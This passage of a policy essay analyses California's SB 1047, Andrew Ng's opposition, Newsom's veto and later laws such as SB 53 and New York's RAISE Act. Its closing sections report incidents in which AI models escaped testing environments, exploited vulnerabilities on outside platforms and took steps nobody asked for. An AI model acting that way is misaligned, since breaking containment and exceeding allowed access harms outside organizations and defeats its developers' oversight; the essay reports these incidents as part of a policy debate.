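**Shutting down other people's copies.** Ng mentioned the shutdown requirement in June without arguing against it. Li and others claimed it would destroy open source, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had said at the town hall that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the June 5 draft made this explicit. Amendments on June 20 made the text less clear. As Brookings points out, they limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled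 by a developer" but put no such limit on "a covered model". The final text applied the limit to both.

That fixed the legal problem but left a practical one. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* called the limit a special exemption for open models, since nobody could shut down every copy in an emergency.

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings judged that this probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts had centuries of experience with reasonable care. The change did not remove Ng's worry about a future jury. Even Zvi wrote that reasonable care ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide it means, though he considered this normal because the same standard applies to almost everything people do. The standard is harder to apply in a new field with few established practices, although the final bill told courts which factors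 to consider.

The amendments also weakened the supporters' best argument, that the state should act before a catastrophe, because the largest penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, complained that the state could use the bill basically only after something terrible had happened. His complaint overlooks court orders, which the attorney general could still seek earlier. But prevention now depended more on developers publishing safety protocols and having outsiders audit them.

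Ng argued in TIME that the amended bill was "less bad" but still harmful, and that it showed little understanding of how developers work. By then the amendments had addressed most of his specific objections about perjury, the division and small teams. Addressing his objection in principle would have meant abandoning the bill's approach, and his concern about legal uncertainty remained partly valid.

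### An example under the final bill

Suppose a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model and fine-tunes it. Someone then uses the result to write precise instructions for a cyberattack on the power grid, and the attack causes $600 million in damage. Under the bill's final text, this damage could count as a critical harm.

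The company's duties before release would have been the same whatever the stranger did later. It would have had to test how modifications might make the model dangerous, take reasonable care to provide safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy.

An outsider who spends $2 million fine-tuning a company's model is not a developer under the bill and has no duties under it. According to Zvi, the original company remains responsible for the fine-tuned copy. The bill's wording is less clear, because it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake. The committee's June version had no such minimum, and Wiener added it to protect people doing small amounts of fine-tuning.

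The company probably couldn't avoid liability through this gap. A court could find that the original model itself "materially enabled" the attack, or that the copy counted as a derivative because the attacker had combined it with other software. The California Legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

The company would still be liable only if it had violated a duty. If its own testers had fine-tuned the model in similar ways and found that it gave attackers no significant help, that would be good evidence of reasonable care. If they had found that it could plan attacks on power grids and the company published it anyway, it would be in serious legal trouble. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a company could hardly call such tampering unforeseeable.

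The penalty for a first violation could reach $12 million, or 10 percent of the training cost. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be far larger.

The company could also dispute causation. In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The bill had an exclusion for information available elsewhere, but other covered models didn't count, so the company couldn't rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's covered model would have given the same instructions.

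If the stranger spends $12 million on fine-tuning, they pass the dollar threshold, but they become a developer only if they also use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. $12 million would buy that much computing only if 10^26 operations cost no more than $40 million. One rough estimate that Zvi cited in June 2024 put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70million, at which rate the necessary fine-tuning would cost about $21 million.

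If the stranger spends $12 million on less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the copy is clearly a derivative. The stranger still has no duties under the bill, and the original company's duty of reasonable care explicitly covers the copy. Oddly, the company's responsibility is clearer in the bill's text here than in the $2 million case.

If prices have fallen enough for the stranger to reach the threshold, the result is a new covered model. The stranger should have written a safety protocol before starting, tested the model and taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Zvi reads the bill as making the stranger responsible for the new model, and Wiener had told the town hall that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model.

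The final text did not fully release the original company. The company's protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model. If the company ignored that possibility, the attorney general could have argued that its own negligence materially enabled the attack. A court might have found both the company and the stranger at fault, and the attorney general would have had a strong reason to pursue the company if the stranger had disappeared or had no money.

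### What negligence law already required

Californians already had a duty to take ordinary care not to injure others, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites as section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code. Even without SB 1047, people who suffered losses in the grid attack could have sued the company if its careless release of a model had led to the attack. They would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, that the harm was foreseeable and that the release helped cause it. The company could have argued that the legal cause was the attacker's crime, not its own conduct.

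Negligence law also has no spending or computing thresholds. The person who spent $2 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill but would still have owed others ordinary care. The bill left these existing rights and duties in place.

Manufacturers of motors and computers don't have to guarantee that nobody will misuse their products, but they can already be liable for their own carelessness. This weakens Ng's claim that the bill would create an impossible new liability for general-purpose tools. It also means the supporters couldn't justify the bill simply by saying that negligent developers should pay. The bill mostly added earlier scrutiny, through published protocols, tests and audits, and a role for the attorney general.

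Another change that worried supporters of open source voided contract terms that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted that liability to users. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, argued that broad liability waivers had been essential to the success of open-source software and that even a light attack on them was radical. Such waivers protect developers from claims by people who accept their licenses. They would have been much less useful in the example above, because most victims of an attack on the power grid would never have accepted the model's license.

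## What the veto and later events show

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 resembled Ng's, but he did not share Ng's view that lawmakers should regulate only the uses of AI. A year after the veto, he signed a law that puts safety duties on the developers of the largest models. That law imposes no new liability for harm, so it provides little evidence of whether SB 1047 would have discouraged open releases.

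### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large system would have had to meet stringent standards even for basic tasks. Ng had made nearly the same complaint with his comparison to electric motors.

Newsom and Ng also agreed that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, but drew different lessons from this. Ng had concluded that the government shouldn't regulate models by computing power. Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill might therefore give the public a false sense of security. His warning is a reason to cover more models or to select them by what they can do, neither of which Ng wanted.

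Newsom also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

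In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng quoted Newsom on the need for evidence but left out most of the rest. He did not mention that the governor had agreed with Wiener about acting early, had worried about smaller models or was open to a state law. He repeated Newsom's praise for evidence-based federal work without saying that this work was the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks. He also did not quote the passage about high-risk settings, even though it supported him best.

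In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed this criticism while there was still time to amend the bill.

The two criticisms are compatible, because a law could cover dangerous small models and exempt large ones used for harmless work. But Newsom's test of where a system is deployed suits hospitals and banks better than the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone using a model to plan a biological attack isn't running it in a setting the state can inspect.

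### Open source and Ng's influence

Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message, although it was central to Ng's campaign. Newsom had raised the subject 12 days earlier in a conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference. Fortune (2024), citing TechCrunch, quoted Newsom as worrying about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

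Newsom was also thinking about the state's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the conference, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he also said there that he felt a deep responsibility to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI.

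Newsom took the argument about open source seriously enough to repeat it in public. It may have influenced his decision, although he gave other reasons in writing. But he could have heard it from many people besides Ng, including Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz. He named none of the bill's opponents in his veto message.

Ng credited many people with the victory. He thanked Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, for organizing community efforts, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, for championing openness. He said Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians" and Garry Tan had organized Y Combinator against the bill. He also called the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha influential.

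OpenAI and Meta also opposed the bill. Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) noted that Newsom had sided with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats.

There is no direct evidence that Ng changed Newsom's mind. He gave the opposition a simple argument and a large audience, which may have mattered a good deal, but Democratic members of Congress, large employers and major investors all had more obvious ways to reach the governor than Ng did through his newsletter for developers. Li's standing with Newsom is clearer, because after the veto he chose her as one of three leaders of an expert group on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

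### California's expert group and SB 53

The group's other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but without any serious discussion of legal liability. An unsigned comment in *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a news item in Ng's newsletter The Batch, praised the group for having "sensibly discarded" the idea of making developers liable when people use their models to cause significant damage.

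In 2024 Ng had relied on studies that found models gave novices little help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later the group, which was led partly by an opponent of SB 1047, reported growing evidence that models could give such help. It also reported growing evidence for concerns about loss of control. Both findings appear in a passage quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

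Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

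New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The table compares the two laws with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
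| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
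| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Lawmakers did not adopt Ng's distinction in SB 53. The law imposes duties on companies for training powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. Newsom accepted the same computing threshold he had criticized in 2024. The legislature acknowledged his point about smaller models only in a finding in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that such models may become dangerous and may then need further legislation.

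SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, leaves out the parts of the earlier bill that Ng had attacked most. It has no duty of reasonable care, no required audits and no shutdown requirement. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Staff at the California State Assembly's privacy committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

This made the law acceptable to some people who usually distrust regulation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, praised it for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs. But Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law. Dropping liability suited both Ng's argument and the companies' interests, so we can't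 tell from the result which of them persuaded the legislature.

### New York, Texas and California's 2026 proposals

New York's legislature had passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), New York began registering large developers in November 2026, with a deadline of January 1.

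Texas passed a law closer to what Ng wanted. In a July 2025 letter, *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, he wrote that the state's first draft had many of the same problems as SB 1047. The final law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June, focuses on specific areas of application and puts more of the burden on government agencies than on private companies.

California, however, added AI regulation in 2026. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, which had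 opposed SB 1047, supported both bills.

Later that month, amid alarm over AI systems that their developers had lost control of, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 gave no state agency either power.

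The legislature has not voted on these proposals. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on them from January. If they pass, California will regulate the technology much more directly than it would have under the bill Ng helped to defeat.

### What Ng has argued since

Ng responded to the new state bills by calling for a delay. In the July 2025 letter, he regretted that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to get anticompetitive rules passed when a technology is new, because few people can yet check what companies say about its dangers. He said regulators can write better rules later, when they know more. He conceded that a ten-year ban on all state AI laws might have gone too far,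 and suggested a two-year ban limited to the most problematic proposals.

In the same letter he compared SB 1047 to holding a hammer maker liable whenever someone misuses a hammer, though the final bill required only reasonable care. He also attacked the RAISE Act, then awaiting Hochul's decision, as ambiguous and harmful to open source. He did not mention SB 53, which was before California's legislature at the time, and his view of that law is unclear.

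By March 2026, Ng supported a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state limits on AI development. In a letter titled *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he warned that a single state could hold back AI development in all the others. He still wanted limits on harmful applications and still accused big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open competitors.

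Ng's June 2026 letter in The Batch was more of a departure. President Trump had just signed an executive order that, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, set up a voluntary system for the government to evaluate frontier models and get early access to them. Ng called the order "a close call" but a reasonable compromise.

Ng was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier ones at finding software vulnerabilities. He expected this to help defenders in the long run, as he had in 2023. In the meantime, he wrote, attackers such as nation states might exploit flaws that defenders hadn't had the resources to fix. He called this a "legitimate risk" and contrasted it with stories about human extinction that he thought had driven earlier bills.

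The order concerns models rather than particular products, so Ng was accepting some government scrutiny of the technology itself. This was not a complete reversal, because he had already conceded that dangerous knowledge might be kept out of training data, and the order's testing was voluntary and created no liability. In the same letter he warned that no regulation is often better than too much. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a short summary of an August interview, reports that he still accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the risks to win favorable rules.

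### Open models after the veto

Developers kept releasing open-weight models after the veto. In 2025 Meta published Llama 4 and OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, and Chinese companies released many more. But two of the most important open developers have since become more closed, and neither seems to have done so because of a safety law.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. The Batch (2026) called this a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama, and linked it to Meta's plans for its own products and its wish to compete for business customers. Alibaba has kept the weights of its best Qwen models private since late 2025 while still publishing smaller ones. In June, The Batch explained that Alibaba wanted revenue from its top models more than the widest possible reach. These are the newsletter's interpretations, and the companies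 may have had other reasons.

Ng had warned that liability would lead companies to close their open models. The cases of Meta and Alibaba show that companies may also do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Ng could still have been right about liability, which might have led them to close more models or close them sooner.

Nothing since 2024 tests Ng's prediction well, because SB 1047 never took effect and nobody can count the releases it would have prevented. Ng can say that open models survived because Newsom vetoed the bill, while its supporters can say that developers would have run the required tests and released the models anyway. Many of these models may also have used fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the bill would not have covered them.

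SB 53 is not a good test of Ng's prediction, which rested on developers' fear of liability. Under SB 53, developers face no new claim for damages when someone else modifies their model and causes a disaster. If open releases continue under the law, they will show that such releases can coexist with transparency rules. The amended RAISE Act won't be a good test either, because it also lacks the provisions that worried Ng most.

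The lobbying charge looks less simple than it did in 2024. In mid-2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that OpenAI joined them after a short delay. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the letter's argument, which Ng also makes, that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign and published its own response, so companies that sell closed models evidently don't all want the same policy on open ones.

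### The feared harms and the motor analogy

Newsom's office justified its November 2026 proposals by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Such problems have led companies to change their practices. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training and tighter security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face.

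None of this appears to have met SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The incidents come closest to the bill's category for models acting with limited human oversight, but that category also required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom's office attributed no deaths or large losses to the incidents and described catastrophe as a risk that would grow without stronger oversight. Other cases are harder to judge because investigators may not know whether an attacker used AI or how much it helped.

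The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for Ng's position. The supporters' forecasts covered several years, and Anthropic's runs into 2027. By June 2026, Ng himself thought the danger of cyberattacks was real. The incidents also do not prove that SB 1047 would have helped. A developer could have had the safety protocol and shutdown capability the bill required and still set up a test incorrectly.

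The incidents do expose a weakness in Ng's comparison with electric motors. The builder of a machine decides what its motor does, but an AI agent receives a goal and chooses many of the steps itself, including some that nobody asked for. Ng had classed a model still in testing as pure technology, but models have now broken into other organizations' systems during testing, before any customer had built anything with them.

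Ng could reply that an agent is already an application, because engineers have given a model tools, a task and perhaps an internet connection. Regulators could then set rules for how companies contain and monitor their agents without regulating the underlying model. This is a reasonable way to keep the distinction between models and applications, but it gives up much of what Ng wanted from it. During a test, the model's developer also runs the agent, so rules for the application would put safety duties on the developer before release, as SB 1047 would have.

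The analogy still works better for misuse of a downloaded model. In that case, someone other than the developer chooses the goal, connects the tools and can decide how closely to supervise the agent. But if the model tends to ignore limits because of how its developer trained it, the user may not know about the problem or be able to fix it.
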